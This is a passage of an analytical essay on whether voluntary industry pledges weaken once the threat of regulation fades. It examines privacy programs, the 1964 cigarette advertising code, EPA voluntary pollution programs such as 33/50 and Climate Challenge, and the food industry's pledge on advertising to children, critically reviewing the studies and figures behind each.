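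The crash explains the other closures less well. Equifax, IBM and Ford were not internet start-ups, though they may have cut discretionary spending when the economy slowed. The crash also doesn't explain the timing of the revival. Online advertising had recovered by the middle of the decade, but the advertising program still relied on associate members in 2006.

The terrorist attacks of September 2001 turned Congress's attention toward security, which may have been one reason the threat of a privacy law faded. That would support the theory, since an outside event would have removed the threat. But the attacks may also have made the public less concerned about privacy, which would have weakened companies' commercial reasons for restraint at the same time. The dates don't separate these effects. The Individual Reference Services Group announced its closure in the same month as the attacks,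 and its members may have decided to close it earlier.

Some programs may also have closed because they had met their goals. The Online Privacy Alliance had called the growing number of posted privacy policies one of the most important signs that self-regulation was working, and by that standard it had largely succeeded among the busiest sites by 1999. Gellman and Dixon count the disappearance of a self-regulatory organization as a failure in itself. That is too strict if its members keep their promises afterwards, but nobody surveyed enough of them to show whether they did.

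### The cigarette code and the 1965 labeling law

The threat of regulation against cigarette makers can be dated more precisely. In January 1964, the US Surgeon General issued a report concluding that smoking causes lung cancer. The FTC then moved to require health warnings on packs from January 1965 and in advertisements from July 1965. Its suggested wording, quoted in the National Commission on Marihuana and Drug Abuse's *History of Tobacco Regulation*, included the statement that smoking may cause death from cancer.

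The nine major cigarette manufacturers announced their own advertising code in the spring of 1964. Time magazine described it as a clear attempt to forestall or soften the FTC's controls. The code banned testimonials from athletes, models who looked younger than 25, and any suggestion that smoking was essential to success or sexual attraction. An independent administrator could veto any advertisement, and a company that ignored the veto faced a penalty of up to $100,000. The companies chose Robert Meyner, a former governor of New Jersey, as administrator, and the code took effect on January 1, 1965.

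The threat eased on July 27, 1965, when the U.S. *Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act* became law. It required a mild warning on packs, but it prevented anyone from requiring a health warning in advertisements until July 1969. The National Commission on Marihuana and Drug Abuse reports that the industry was said to have accepted the label in return for this protection.

In 1966, within a year, Lorillard, the maker of Kent cigarettes, became the first of the nine companies to leave the code. American Tobacco soon followed. Calfee's 1985 history of cigarette advertising for the Federal Trade Commission points to a cause other than the fading threat of regulation. The FTC had discouraged companies from advertising the tar and nicotine content of their cigarettes since 1960. In 1966 it began to encourage such claims, which the code's administrator still opposed. Lorillard was about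 to launch a low-tar brand, and it left as soon as it received the FTC's letter.

Enforcement of the code also weakened. *The tobacco industry's code of advertising in the United States* (Richards, Tye and Fischer, 1996) reviewed cigarette advertising since 1964 and found that companies had regularly violated the code's main provisions. The industry had quietly dismantled the enforcement arrangements soon after adopting the code, and it left them out of the 1990 revision. That timing is too vague to show whether the 1965 law caused the dismantling.

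The code may have had little effect to begin with. Pontius (1966), in *Decision and Aftermath*, compared advertisements from before and after January 1965, when the FTC's rule was still pending. Those for Pall Mall, Chesterfield and Lucky Strike were much the same. One Camel commercial had shown men flying through a hurricane and then enjoying a cigarette. The company kept the pictures and rewrote the words for about $400. Pontius found some changes, such as older-looking models and fewer health claims about filters, but he thought them too subtle for most viewers to notice.

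As with privacy, the cigarette industry offered more when the threat came back. In 1969 the ban on required warnings was about to expire, and the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting, threatened to take cigarette commercials off the air. According to Time's *Tobacco*, the manufacturers then offered to end all television and radio advertising by September 1970, which went far beyond the 1964 code.

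The companies may also have had a commercial reason for their 1969 offer. Stations had been broadcasting anti-smoking messages since 1967, and these stopped when Congress banned cigarette commercials in a 1970 law. Calfee cites evidence that the industry favored the ban and was likely to gain from it. The offer is therefore weaker evidence for the theory than the revival of the advertising privacy program.

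Another cigarette pledge lasted. In 1970, while the FTC was considering a rule on the subject, the major companies signed a non-binding agreement to print the FTC's tar and nicotine figures in their advertisements. Calfee found that they were still doing so consistently 15 years later, though they occasionally used other measurements. The FTC could have returned to its rule, so the threat of regulation may never have fully disappeared. Companies with low-tar brands also had a reason to publish the figures, which helped them sell cigarettes.

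### The survivors missing from the record

These histories include so many failures partly because people looked for them. Suppose that 40 of every 100 voluntary programs close within five years whatever lawmakers do. A historian who studied only those 40 could still find that the threat of regulation had faded before many of the closures, because most proposed laws never pass. To learn whether the threat mattered, we would also need to know how many programs closed while it remained and how many survived after it faded.

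Gellman and Dixon say they covered the leading programs, so their list was not meant to include only failures. They acknowledge that other programs may have disappeared without leaving a record. Their short list also leaves out a large survivor, TRUSTe, which they say had changed too much over the years and needed its own discussion. TRUSTe had more than 500 licensees in 1999, when BBBOnLine had issued seals to 42 sites, and it was still operating in 2011.

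The report also lacks a proper comparison group. The closest thing is the US-EU Safe Harbor, which began in 2000 and was still running in 2011. American companies that certified they met certain privacy standards could more easily receive personal data from Europe. This benefit depended on European law, so it did not disappear when lawmakers in Washington lost interest in privacy. Gellman and Dixon credit the program's survival largely to the government's role. A single program with a different purpose cannot show what would have happened to the others if the domestic threat had continued.

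The programs that survived did not always work well. Three studies of the Safe Harbor found that many, and perhaps most, of the companies claiming to take part did not meet its requirements. TRUSTe had a similar problem. In a 2006 analysis that Gellman and Dixon cite, Ben Edelman found that a web-safety service rated 5.4% of TRUSTe's certified sites as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the other sites he examined.

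## Environmental agency programs and the firms that joined late

Several US environmental programs have a good comparison group, which the privacy programs and the cigarette code lack. Plants that stayed out had to report the same pollution figures as plants that joined, so researchers can compare the two groups. In one industry, they can also see how plants behaved while the EPA proposed a rule and then tightened it.

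### Metal finishers and the wastewater rule

Metal finishers plate, coat and polish metal parts, mostly in small, privately owned shops. In 1995 the EPA proposed limits on the wastewater that they and other metalworking plants could discharge. In 2001 it proposed stricter limits and argued against exempting metal finishers. The rule was a serious threat to them because of its high cost. In February 2003 the EPA exempted them because of that cost, after its analysis showed that the rule would close half of the industry's job shops, which finish parts for other companies.

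While the rule was pending, the EPA and several trade associations set up the Strategic Goals Program, which ran from the end of 1997 to 2002. Plants that joined promised to meet seven goals by 2002, measured against 1992 levels. The goals included halving water use, cutting energy use by 25% and cutting releases of organic chemicals by 90%. In return, members got free environmental audits, technical help and interns to do the paperwork. By the end, 550 plants had joined.

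Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton (2009), in *Evaluating the role of EPA policy levers*, studied 199 plants, 65 of them members. They used TRI figures on air emissions, although the proposed rule covered wastewater. Their reasoning was that the same processes produce both kinds of pollution, so a plant that changed its solvents or metals to clean up its water would probably clean up its air too. Average air emissions per plant, in pounds, were:

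| Group | 1995 | 1996 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 members | 3,464 | 4,595 | 3,472 | 3,214 |
| 134 non-members | 9,805 | 7,964 | 5,446 | 4,290 |

Between 1995 and 2003, average pollution fell by 7% among members and by 56% among non-members. This doesn't mean that the program backfired, because the non-members included some very large polluters, and plants that started out dirtier tended to make bigger cuts whether or not they joined.

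The economists adjusted for starting emissions, size, location and other traits. Because plants chose whether to join, the economists also replaced each plant's actual membership with its predicted likelihood of joining. The best predictor was belonging to the industry's main trade association, which raised the chance of joining by about 38 percentage points. Over the whole period, plants that were likely to join cut their emissions somewhat more than others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

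The result changes when the period is split around 1999 and 2000. Members cut their total air emissions by less than non-members in the early years and by more in the later years. The pattern was weaker for emissions from stacks and vents alone, where the early difference was not significant and the later one was only marginally significant.

Brouhle and colleagues suggest that members, which were relatively clean to begin with, may have needed time and technical help to find further cuts, or that the stricter proposal of 2001 may have pushed them to show the EPA that the voluntary program was working. The program's 2002 deadline could also have produced a late rush. The data cannot distinguish among these explanations, but members' effort did grow while the threat of regulation was growing.

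### How strong the evidence on the threat is

The economists also concluded that the threat of the rule reduced emissions among both members and non-members. They measured the threat by the share of a plant's air emissions that came from chemicals the rule would have covered. They estimated that a plant whose share fell by 10 percentage points ended up with total emissions about 27% lower than a similar plant whose share stayed the same.

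Some of this link is arithmetic. If a hypothetical plant emits 1,000 pounds of covered chemicals and 1,000 pounds of others, halving the covered emissions reduces its total by 25% and the covered share from 50% to 33%. Both would fall even if the plant made the change to save money on solvents and did not know about the rule.

The average plant's covered share also changed little, falling 3 percentage points from 39%. By the same estimate, that would account for a drop in emissions of only about 9%. The threat may have reduced emissions by more than that, because a plant may respond to a danger facing its whole industry as well as to its own exposure. But the measure cannot detect an effect that was the same for all plants. The economists also had no figures on output, so they could not distinguish a plant that had cut its pollution from one that had lost business.

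The study is therefore suggestive evidence that the threat of regulation mattered. It fits the results from Ohio, where Griffiths and colleagues found larger cuts at plants the state had invited, whether or not they joined. A stronger test would compare metal finishers with a similar industry that never faced the rule.

### After the exemption

The exemption in February 2003 would be a good test of whether conduct slips when a threat disappears, but the study's data stop at the end of that year. Average emissions were 18% lower in 2003 than in 2002, so there was no immediate rebound. But one year is weak evidence because emissions vary a lot from year to year, which is why the economists averaged pairs of years in their main analysis. Plants would also have had little reason to remove equipment within ten months.

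Members had promised to meet their goals by 2002, so the pledge had already expired when the EPA exempted the industry. In explaining the exemption, the agency cited the number of shops that would otherwise close and did not credit the program.

The finding that members improved later applies only to plants that joined early. Brouhle and colleagues left out plants that joined in 2000 or 2001, about half of all members, because those plants had too little time to make large cuts before the program ended. In another program, the late joiners did the least.

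### Climate Challenge

In 1993 President Clinton promised to bring US greenhouse gas emissions back to their 1990 level by 2000. The administration was looking into tradable emission credits, which worried electric utilities because they were among the largest emitters. Their trade associations responded by negotiating a voluntary program, Climate Challenge, with the Department of Energy. The department wrote on its website that an effective voluntary effort might remove the need for legislation.

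Each utility set its own commitment for 2000, such as running its plants more efficiently or switching to cleaner fuels, and reported on its progress every year. Utilities faced no penalty for missing a commitment and could leave the program at any time. By 2000 they had signed 124 agreements, and the signatories accounted for about 60% of the industry's 1990 carbon emissions.

Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, compared 132 large investor-owned utilities. They counted 62 as early joiners because these utilities signed at a public ceremony with Vice President Al Gore in March 1995, after helping to negotiate the program's rules. Another 21 joined between late 1995 and 1998, and 49 never joined.

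The early joiners were under more pressure. Their states' members of Congress had stronger environmental voting records, and the early joiners spent more on proceedings before regulators. They were also more likely to belong to the trade association and to be among the biggest sellers of electricity in their state. They had invested more in air pollution controls before they joined. Late joiners had invested less in these controls than even the utilities that never joined.

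Once in the program, early joiners emitted significantly less carbon dioxide per unit of electricity than non-members. Neither the late joiners nor the membership as a whole differed significantly from non-members. Delmas and Montes-Sancho estimated the relative cut at 14.1% for early joiners and 1.6% for all members.

These percentages should be read with some caution. In an example from the same paper, an early joiner goes from 0.69 to 0.204 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, which would be a cut of about 70%. The statistical model also compares utilities' emission rates from 1996 to 2000 without subtracting each utility's starting rate. It adjusts for fuel mix, plant age and earlier spending on pollution controls, but early joiners may still have been cleaner before the program began.

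The two percentages are also hard to reconcile. If 62 utilities cut emissions by 14.1% and 21 cut nothing, the average would be about 10.5%, not 1.6%. The figures come from separate models, and the estimate for all members is too imprecise to rule out either no effect or a fairly large one.

Delmas and Montes-Sancho call the late joiners' participation symbolic. They infer this from emissions results and did not observe what happened inside the companies, so they could not distinguish a utility that tried to cut its emissions and failed from one that never tried. With only 21 late joiners, the study could also have missed a modest improvement. Still, the late joiners' low earlier spending on pollution controls also suggests that their participation was symbolic.

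### How a program can weaken as it grows

In a hypothetical example, 50 firms start a program and each cuts its emissions by 10% more than non-members do. Another 50 firms then join but make no extra cuts. The average extra cut among members falls from 10% to 5%, even though the founders are still making their cuts and the pledge has not changed. Because membership has doubled, anyone who judged the program by its size would think it was twice as strong.

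Firms that plan to do little may still join a voluntary program, partly to avoid the attention that staying out attracts once most of the industry has joined. Nine months after the Climate Challenge ceremony, the Council on Economic Priorities, a non-profit, named Virginia Power among the nation's worst polluters, in part because it had not joined. A utility could avoid that kind of criticism by signing, which required almost nothing of it.

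A late joiner may also think its own effort no longer matters. In October 1996 the Department of Energy announced that members had committed to reduce, avoid or absorb more than 44 million metric tons of carbon by 2000, nearly half of the total cut the US had promised internationally. A company that joined after this could reasonably expect the program to look successful without its help. Journalists may also have lost interest by then, which makes it less likely that anyone will check.

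Delmas and Montes-Sancho suggest that the active early joiners, which had more at stake politically, preferred a large program with some idle members to a small one. Leaving in protest would have drawn attention to the idle members and perhaps ended the program. The experiments by Malhotra and colleagues back this reasoning, since a shallow pledge by a whole industry substantially reduced support for regulation.

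This kind of weakening can start while the threat of regulation is still strong, because the first members' efforts protect everyone. A fading threat would probably make it worse, since firms that join later would then have only their reputation to think about. However, Delmas and Montes-Sancho did not track how the national threat changed between 1995 and 2000. They found that utilities under more pressure did more, but they did not show that the same utility does less when pressure falls.

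In the metal-finishing program, even the early joiners, plants that joined before 2000, did no better than non-members for the first few years. In Climate Challenge, joining early is a sign of pressure and commitment partly because the early utilities had spent a year writing the rules.

### Why studies of 33/50 disagree

The EPA's first big voluntary program, 33/50, asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. The EPA invited the largest polluters first, in early 1991. By 1995 it had invited 10,167 companies, of which 1,294 joined. Participants could set their own targets, and the EPA promised not to penalize companies that stayed out or fell short.

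In 1994, a year early, total releases met the goal of a 50% cut. But the baseline year was three years before the program began, so some of the cuts came before anyone had joined. The Montreal Protocol, an international treaty, was also already phasing out two of the chemicals because they damage the ozone layer. Researchers who compared members with non-members have reached opposite conclusions about the program's effect.

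Innes and Sam (2008) give the most favorable estimate in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*. They followed 319 manufacturers from 1989 to 1995 and adjusted for the possibility that companies already planning to clean up were more likely to join. They estimated that membership reduced releases by more than 45% of members' 1990 average. Khanna and Damon (1999) had estimated the effect at less than 19%.

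Between 70% and 85% of the effect that Innes and Sam found came in 1992, the program's first full year. The invitation may have prompted members to make easy cuts. But some members may already have had projects under way when they signed, and adjusting for self-selection may not remove all of those projects' effects from the estimate.

Part of the disagreement is about how to treat changes that affected every company. Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, allowed for these changes and found that the program's effect disappeared. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Innes and Sam also allowed for them and still found a large effect.

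The choice of companies also makes a difference. These are the changes in releases of the 17 chemicals between 1991 and 1995, before any statistical adjustment:

| Companies compared | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| All companies in the EPA's records (1,287 members, 6,143 non-members) | −41.8% | −30.4% |
| Vidovic and Khanna's publicly traded companies (197 and 171) | −42.4% | −43.6% |
| Innes and Sam's manufacturers (118 and 94) | −50.4% | −33.9% |

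Vidovic and Khanna's sample shows no advantage for members even in the raw figures, while the other two show a clear one. The figures for all companies are the most complete, but they mix large corporations with small firms that may have had little in common with the typical member. Innes and Sam's figures are averages across companies, so a small polluter counts as much as a large one.

Researchers have also disagreed about who took part. The EPA counted a company as a member even if only one of its plants had committed. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, obtained records of which plants had signed up. Of the 2,034 plants they studied, all belonging to member companies, the 126 that had made their own commitments cut their releases by 46.3%, and the other 1,908 by 42.8%. After adjusting for other factors, they found no sign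 that a plant's commitment had reduced its releases.

Whether participating plants did better than their sister plants is a narrower question than whether the program worked. If a company's pledge led its head office to order cuts at every plant, comparing the two groups would show no effect. Gamper-Rabindran (2006) instead treated every plant of a member company as a participant and, according to Vidovic and Khanna, also found results consistent with no effect. Bi and Khanna (2009) counted only plants that had themselves committed as participants, but compared them with all other plants, including those of companies that never joined. They found a significant reduction.

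In the full records, 33/50 members as a group cut more than non-members, but whether researchers conclude that joining was the cause depends on choices about which they reasonably differ.

Companies may have had more to gain from the EPA's 33/50 program than public praise. The EPA said members would get no relief from normal enforcement. Yet Innes and Sam estimated that by 1995, membership had lowered the number of inspections at a company's plants by 37% and the likelihood of an enforcement action by 44%. Companies that had recently faced enforcement were also more likely to join.

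If this is right, the pressure behind 33/50 came partly from laws already in force. That pressure depends on how many inspectors the government employs and what it tells them to look for, not on whether Congress is about to pass a new law.

### Climate Wise and a lead that disappeared

The early lead of Climate Wise members also raises a question about what counts as decay, because it disappeared while the program was still running. Brouhle and colleagues report that Morgenstern and colleagues found a drop in members' fuel use that did not last beyond the program's first years. The program's closure therefore did not cause the effect to disappear.

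The gap between members and non-members may have closed because members lost interest or because non-members caught up. Lyon and Maxwell have argued that voluntary programs spread knowledge of cheap ways to cut pollution, first to members and then to everyone else. If so, the gap would close because the program had succeeded.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that members reduce their fuel use from 100 to 95 in the first year while non-members stay at 100. If the gap has closed by the third year, it could be because members have slipped back to 100 or because non-members have learned from them and reached 95. Researchers need to look at each group's own fuel use to tell which happened.

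### When the government ends a program

A program can also end because its sponsor closes it. The EPA ended 33/50 in 1995, Climate Challenge finished in 2000, and the Strategic Goals Program finished in 2002, each in the year its goals were due. The drop to zero members in these three programs is not evidence that companies broke their promises. In the online advertising program, by contrast, members left while it was still open.

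A sponsor can also take away benefits that members were counting on. The EPA's Performance Track offered participating companies less frequent reporting, more flexible air permits and faster reviews of water permits. When the EPA ended the program, even companies that were still keeping their pledges lost these benefits. If their conduct later got worse, the end of the program would be a more likely cause than a weaker threat of new laws.

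33/50 is the best case for seeing what companies do after a sponsor withdraws, because their plants went on reporting to the TRI. Hoang, McGuire and Prakash (2016), in *Is there Life after Death?*, followed about 20,000 plants until 2013. They weighted releases by toxicity and compared participating plants with others, relative to the years 1988 to 1990. Participants' releases were lower by these amounts:

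| Period | The 17 chemicals in the program | Other TRI chemicals |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–1995 (program running) | 25% | 10% |
| 1996–2004 | 33% | 26% |
| 2005–2013 | 28% | 58% |

The differences between the three periods are not statistically significant for the chemicals the program covered. Hoang and colleagues describe the later cuts as additional, but every figure in the table is relative to the years before the program. Participants therefore kept their lead for 18 years without clearly extending it.

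The figures for other chemicals are harder to interpret. Participants may have applied what they had learned to chemicals the program did not cover. But an advantage over nonparticipants that keeps growing long after the program closed could also mean that participating plants were changing for unrelated reasons. Those reasons might also explain some of their advantage in the 17 chemicals the program did cover.

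Hoang and colleagues tried to address this by using the EPA's first round of invitations as an instrumental variable, and found much larger effects of 66% during the program and more than 90% afterwards. The method works only if the EPA did not choose the first companies it invited for their pollution. Hoang and colleagues say it chose them from a Fortune magazine ranking, but Innes and Sam, as well as Vidovic and Khanna, say it invited the companies with the largest releases. A third method gave much smaller effects and failed a test of its assumptions. The simpler comparison in the table is probably the most useful of the three.

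Outside pressure also continued after 33/50 ended. The TRI still made each plant's releases public, and many of the program's chemicals were coming under federal rules on hazardous air pollutants in the 1990s. Plants that had cut their releases therefore had legal reasons not to raise them again.

Participants kept their emissions down better than they kept up their efforts to prevent pollution. Plants also report to the EPA what they do to prevent pollution at its source, such as changing raw materials or stopping leaks. During the program, participants took on average 0.6 more of these steps than non-participants. They stayed ahead after 1995, but by a shrinking margin. A 2013 study by Innes, Sam and a co-author, which Hoang and colleagues cite, found that members' environmental patents rose during the program and fell after it ended. Plants kept the improvements they had already paid for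 but did less to find new ones, which roughly fits the distinction between lasting investments and recurring costs.

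## Children's food advertising after Congress stopped the federal guidelines

In December 2011, Congress stopped four federal agencies from finishing guidelines on food marketing to children. The industry's own pledge to limit advertising to children survived, and companies have tightened it several times since. This is surprising because food companies lose sales every year that they limit this advertising, so such a pledge should be among the first to weaken when lawmakers lose interest.

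### Guidelines that nobody had to follow

The FTC had tried to restrict advertising to children decades earlier. Westen recalls in *Government Regulation of Food Marketing to Children* that the agency proposed in 1978 to ban all television advertising to children too young to understand that a commercial is trying to sell them something. For children of about eight to eleven, it proposed to ban commercials for highly sugared foods. Congress responded with the *Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act of 1980*, which took away the FTC's power to issue rules restricting children's advertising as unfair.

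The FTC can still act against deceptive advertising, and the Network for Public Health Law's *Unhealthy food advertising to children* (2022) argues that the agency should use this power against food commercials. But since 1980, a broad restriction would probably have needed a new law, so the threat of regulation was fairly weak from the start.

The industry's pledge, the Children's Food and Beverage Advertising Initiative, began in November 2006. BBB National Programs, which now runs it, says on its page *Children's Food & Beverage Advertising Initiative (CFBAI)* that the FTC and the Institute of Medicine had recommended that industry do more about childhood obesity. Ten companies joined at first, including Coca-Cola, Kraft and McDonald's. They agreed either to promote only healthier products in advertising directed mainly at children under 12 or not to advertise to these children at all.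 Each company wrote its own definition of "healthier".

In 2009 Congress told the FTC, the Food and Drug Administration, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture to recommend standards for food marketed to children up to age 17. The agencies formed the Interagency Working Group on Food Marketed to Children, which published a draft, *Preliminary Proposed Nutrition Principles to Guide Industry Self-Regulatory Efforts*, in April 2011, nine months after the deadline. The group proposed that foods marketed to children contribute something to a healthy diet, such as fruit or whole grains, and stay under limits for saturated fat, trans fat, added sugar and sodium. The agencies wanted all products in the ten most heavily marketed categories to comply by 2016, and admitted that a large percentage of existing products would not meet the standards.

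Companies could ignore the guidelines without penalty. The FTC's *Statement of the Commission Concerning the Interagency Working Group* (2011) added that no agency intended them as a first step toward binding rules. It also said the FTC preferred a voluntary approach, partly because the First Amendment limits government control of advertising.

*How Sugar Daddy Lobbyists Killed the War on Obesity*, a 2012 Reuters investigation in The Fiscal Times, describes how food companies fought the guidelines. Companies argued that the guidelines could become mandatory and would end the marketing of 88 of the 100 most popular food products. An industry-funded report assumed that companies would cut one in five food ads and predicted that this would eliminate 75,000 jobs. The food and beverage groups that opposed the guidelines had spent more than $175 million on lobbying of all kinds since 2009, up from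 $83 million in the previous three years.

Margo Wootan, nutrition director at the Center for Science in the Public Interest, an advocacy group, suggested another reason for the opposition. She told Congress that the agencies' work may have exposed how weak the industry's pledge was (Wootan, 2011, *Statement of Margo G. Wootan, D.Sc*). An official standard would have given anyone a way to measure the pledge. Researchers did use the unfinished draft for this purpose, and much of the evidence below relies on it.

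### How the guidelines stalled

On July 12, 2011, a group that included the chief executives of Kellogg, General Mills and Nestlé USA met White House officials. Two people who attended said the group opposed government action and favored voluntary steps. That month the Initiative announced uniform nutrition criteria to replace the companies' separate definitions. Wootan welcomed the change but objected that Cocoa Puffs and sugary Popsicles would qualify.

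Congress approved a spending law on December 17, 2011, that barred the FTC from using its funds to complete the guidelines unless the agencies followed an executive order on rulemaking. May explains in *Congress Restricts Funds for FTC Report on Food Marketing to Children* (2011) that the order requires a cost-benefit analysis. The agencies said that nobody had ever required one for voluntary guidelines and that it would cost too much. In March 2012, the FTC's chairman told Congress it was "probably time to move on". Congress repeated the restriction in its 2014 spending law, as the nutrition professor Marion Nestle noted in *Congress on curbing food marketing to kids* (2014).

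The industry's pledge seems to have helped stop the guidelines. A spokesman for Senator Dick Durbin, who led the Senate subcommittee that funded the FTC, told Reuters that Durbin had accepted the restriction because the industry was moving to regulate itself. That may not have been his only reason, since Kraft was based in his home state. Jo Ann Emerson, who wrote the restriction in the House, argued instead that the guidelines would inevitably become mandatory.

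### What came before each revision

| Main change | Took effect | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform nutrition criteria | End of 2013 | The federal draft guidelines of April 2011 |
| Stricter criteria, with limits on added sugar | January 2020 | A new federal nutrition label |
| Explicit coverage of streaming, podcasts, gaming and paid influencers | January 2026 | A federal strategy on children's health and studies of online marketing |

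Companies announced the uniform criteria while the agencies were still working on the guidelines, but did not have to meet the criteria until two years after Congress intervened. They could have abandoned or delayed the criteria but went ahead with them, and the number of participating companies grew from 16 in early 2012 to 21 today.

The Initiative announced its next criteria in 2018. It timed them to match a new federal label that had to show added sugar, according to *Assessing the Public Health Impacts of the Children's Food and Beverage Advertising Initiative*, an evaluation by the research institute RTI (Muth, Karns and Hayes, 2021). The label rule was binding but did not restrict advertising. It explains why the Initiative switched from limiting total sugar to limiting added sugar, but not why it made the limits stricter. The Initiative estimated that about 40% of the products companies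 had approved for children's advertising in 2017 would fail the new criteria. Muth and colleagues estimated 21%, perhaps partly because they checked only calories, saturated fat, added sugar and sodium.

The 2026 revision changed the text of the pledge more than its scope. BBB National Programs explains in *Notes on Updates to CFBAI's Core Principles, 8th Edition* (2026) that the pledge already covered the newer media in practice, although the principles had not listed them. Listing them still matters because outsiders can hold companies to written commitments. The revision also clarified that the pledge does not cover posts by people with no material connection to the company. A company can now cite reliable tools that exclude children under 13 as evidence that it did not direct an ad at children, although a child watching on a parent's account could still see the ad.

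Federal interest in children's diets had revived a few months earlier. Cooley's *MAHA Food Strategy Puts Chemicals, Dyes, GRAS and Kids' Marketing Under the Microscope* (2025), a law firm's summary, reports that a September 2025 federal strategy directed agencies to "explore" possible industry guidelines on marketing unhealthy foods to children. Nestle thought this was far too weak. BBB National Programs attributes the revision to changes in digital media, while FoodNavigator's *Food companies further limit advertising to children across digital media* points to research on YouTube from the previous summer. The timing fits both of these explanations, as well as renewed federal interest.

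Stronger pressure came only after the revision. Crawford (2026) reported in *UPF legislation raises stakes for food labeling and child-directed marketing* that a Senate committee advanced a bill in July 2026, with support from both parties, to restrict food advertising directed at children. So only the 2011 criteria were clearly a response to a direct federal challenge to the pledge.

### What children saw on television

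The pledges' early results were poor. Kunkel, Castonguay and Filer (2015) compared food commercials on children's programs in 2007 and 2013, before the uniform criteria took effect. Every participating company met its own nutritional standards, but products in the poorest nutritional category made up 80.5% of the foods advertised in 2013, up slightly from 79.4% in 2007. The researchers blamed weak standards and the companies that had not joined.

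*Trends in Children's Exposure to Food and Beverage Advertising on Television* (Powell, Leider and colleagues, 2024) used television ratings to estimate how many food ads the average child saw. Between 2013 and 2022, the number fell by 77.6% for children aged 2 to 5 and by 78.5% for those aged 6 to 11. On children's programs, defined as those with an audience made up of at least 35% children aged 2 to 11, it fell by 95.1% for the younger group and 97.0% for the older.

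These are the figures for the older group:

| Food ads seen per year, ages 6 to 11 | 2013 | 2018 | 2022 | Change, 2013–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members' ads, all programs | 2,868 | 1,525 | 462 | −83.9% |
| Non-members' ads, all programs | 1,992 | 1,553 | 583 | −70.7% |
| Members' ads, children's programs | 1,293 | 555 | 27 | −97.9% |
| Non-members' ads, children's programs | 452 | 387 | 25 | −94.5% |

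Children were also watching much less television. In surveys cited by Powell and colleagues, the time children up to age 8 spent watching traditional television fell by more than half between 2013 and 2020. The decline affected members' and non-members' ads alike, so comparing the two groups gives a rough estimate of what the pledge achieved.

Children aged 6 to 11 would have seen about 839 ads from members in 2022 if those ads had fallen at the same rate as non-members' ads. They saw 462, or 377 fewer. Their total exposure fell by 3,814 ads, so the pledge could account for about 10% of the decline. The same calculation gives 12% for younger children, and leaving out restaurant ads hardly changes either result.

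The pledge accounted for a larger share of the decline in the earlier years. By 2018, children aged 6 to 11 were seeing 711 fewer member ads than they would have if members had followed the non-members' trend. That was about 40% of the total decline of 1,783 ads by then. After 2018, both groups' ads fell steeply, probably because children were leaving television, and there were far fewer ads left for the pledge to prevent.

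If the number of ads per hour had stayed the same, halving television viewing time would have cut the younger children's exposure from 4,611 ads a year to about 2,300, but they saw only 1,035. Causes other than reduced viewing can therefore explain at most about 1,270 of the 3,576 ads that disappeared, or 36%, and probably less, since viewing fell by more than half. Some of this remaining reduction would also have come from advertisers, with or without pledges, following children online.

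For younger children, a reasonable estimate of the pledge's share is between an eighth and a third of the decline. Even this range is uncertain. Non-members may have cut back because the pledge changed what the public expected of them, which would make its true share larger. Or they may have bought advertising slots that members had given up, which would make it smaller. Non-members' ads on children's programs did rise in 2014, from 452 to 588 a year among the older children, while members' ads fell.

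### Whether the advertised food got healthier

Powell and colleagues also checked packaged foods and drinks against the Working Group's draft limits on saturated fat, trans fat, sugar and sodium. They counted a product as unhealthy if it exceeded any one of them. For children aged 6 to 11, the unhealthy shares were:

| Source of the ads | 2013 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Members, children's programs | 94.6% | 51.0% |
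| Non-members, children's programs | 89.8% | 79.3% |
| Members, all programs | 85.1% | 68.9% |
| Non-members, all programs | 71.3% | 67.3% |

The figures for younger children are similar, and members' share on children's programs fell to 51.5%. Members improved by about 44 percentage points where the pledge applied, and non-members by about 10. This is the best evidence that the stricter criteria changed what companies advertised. But by 2022 the average child saw only about two member ads a month on children's programs. Across all programs, members' ads were no healthier than non-members' ads.

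The improvement was also uneven across products. On children's programs, the share of cereal ads for unhealthy products fell from 98% to about 30%. By 2022, almost no drink ads on these programs were for unhealthy products, but nearly all ads for snacks or sweets still were.

Critics have published much worse figures. In *Changing the Channels*, Reat, Ribakove and Wootan (2019) recorded six hours of children's programming on each of 12 channels in 2018 and found that 99% of food ads failed the Working Group's standards. Powell and colleagues' figure for that year was about 70%, but the two are not comparable because Reat and colleagues also counted restaurant ads and required foods to contain something healthy, such as fruit or whole grains. They found that two-thirds of the ads failed even the industry's own criteria, but this does not show that members broke their promises, because the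 sample included companies outside the Initiative.

The Initiative publishes a list of products that meet its criteria and that companies say they may advertise to children. Powell and colleagues cite an analysis which found that in 2021 companies advertised only 35% of the listed products on children's television, and that these were less nutritious than the rest. Yogurts made up 53% of the listed foods but only 2% of members' food ads that children saw on these channels, while cereals made up 13% of the listed foods and 62% of the ads. A company can therefore improve its list with little change to the ads children see.

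Even full compliance would do little for children's diets directly. Muth and colleagues matched nutrition labels to the 2017 grocery purchases of households with children up to age 8. The listed products supplied about 1% of the calories these households bought and 1.3% of the added sugar. If companies had already reformulated these products to meet the 2020 criteria, added sugar would have fallen by 2.4%. That must be 2.4% of the sugar in the listed products, or about 0.03% of all the added sugar the households bought. The calculation leaves out any benefit from children seeing fewer ads for other foods.

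### Advertising outside the pledge

The pledge applies to a television program only if children make up a large enough share of its audience. The threshold was 35% until the Initiative lowered it to 30% in January 2020, according to the RTI evaluation. A percentage threshold misses popular family programs. For example, the pledge would cover a cartoon watched by 200,000 people, 100,000 (50%) of them children. It would not cover a talent show watched by 10 million people, 2 million (20%) of them children, although that is 20 times as many children.

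By 2022, more than 90% of the food ads children saw on television aired during programs that fell below the 35% threshold for children's programming. Lowering the threshold further would not have helped much, because Powell and colleagues found that even at 20%, children's programs would have accounted for only about a fifth of the ads children saw. They recommend restricting ads by time of day instead.

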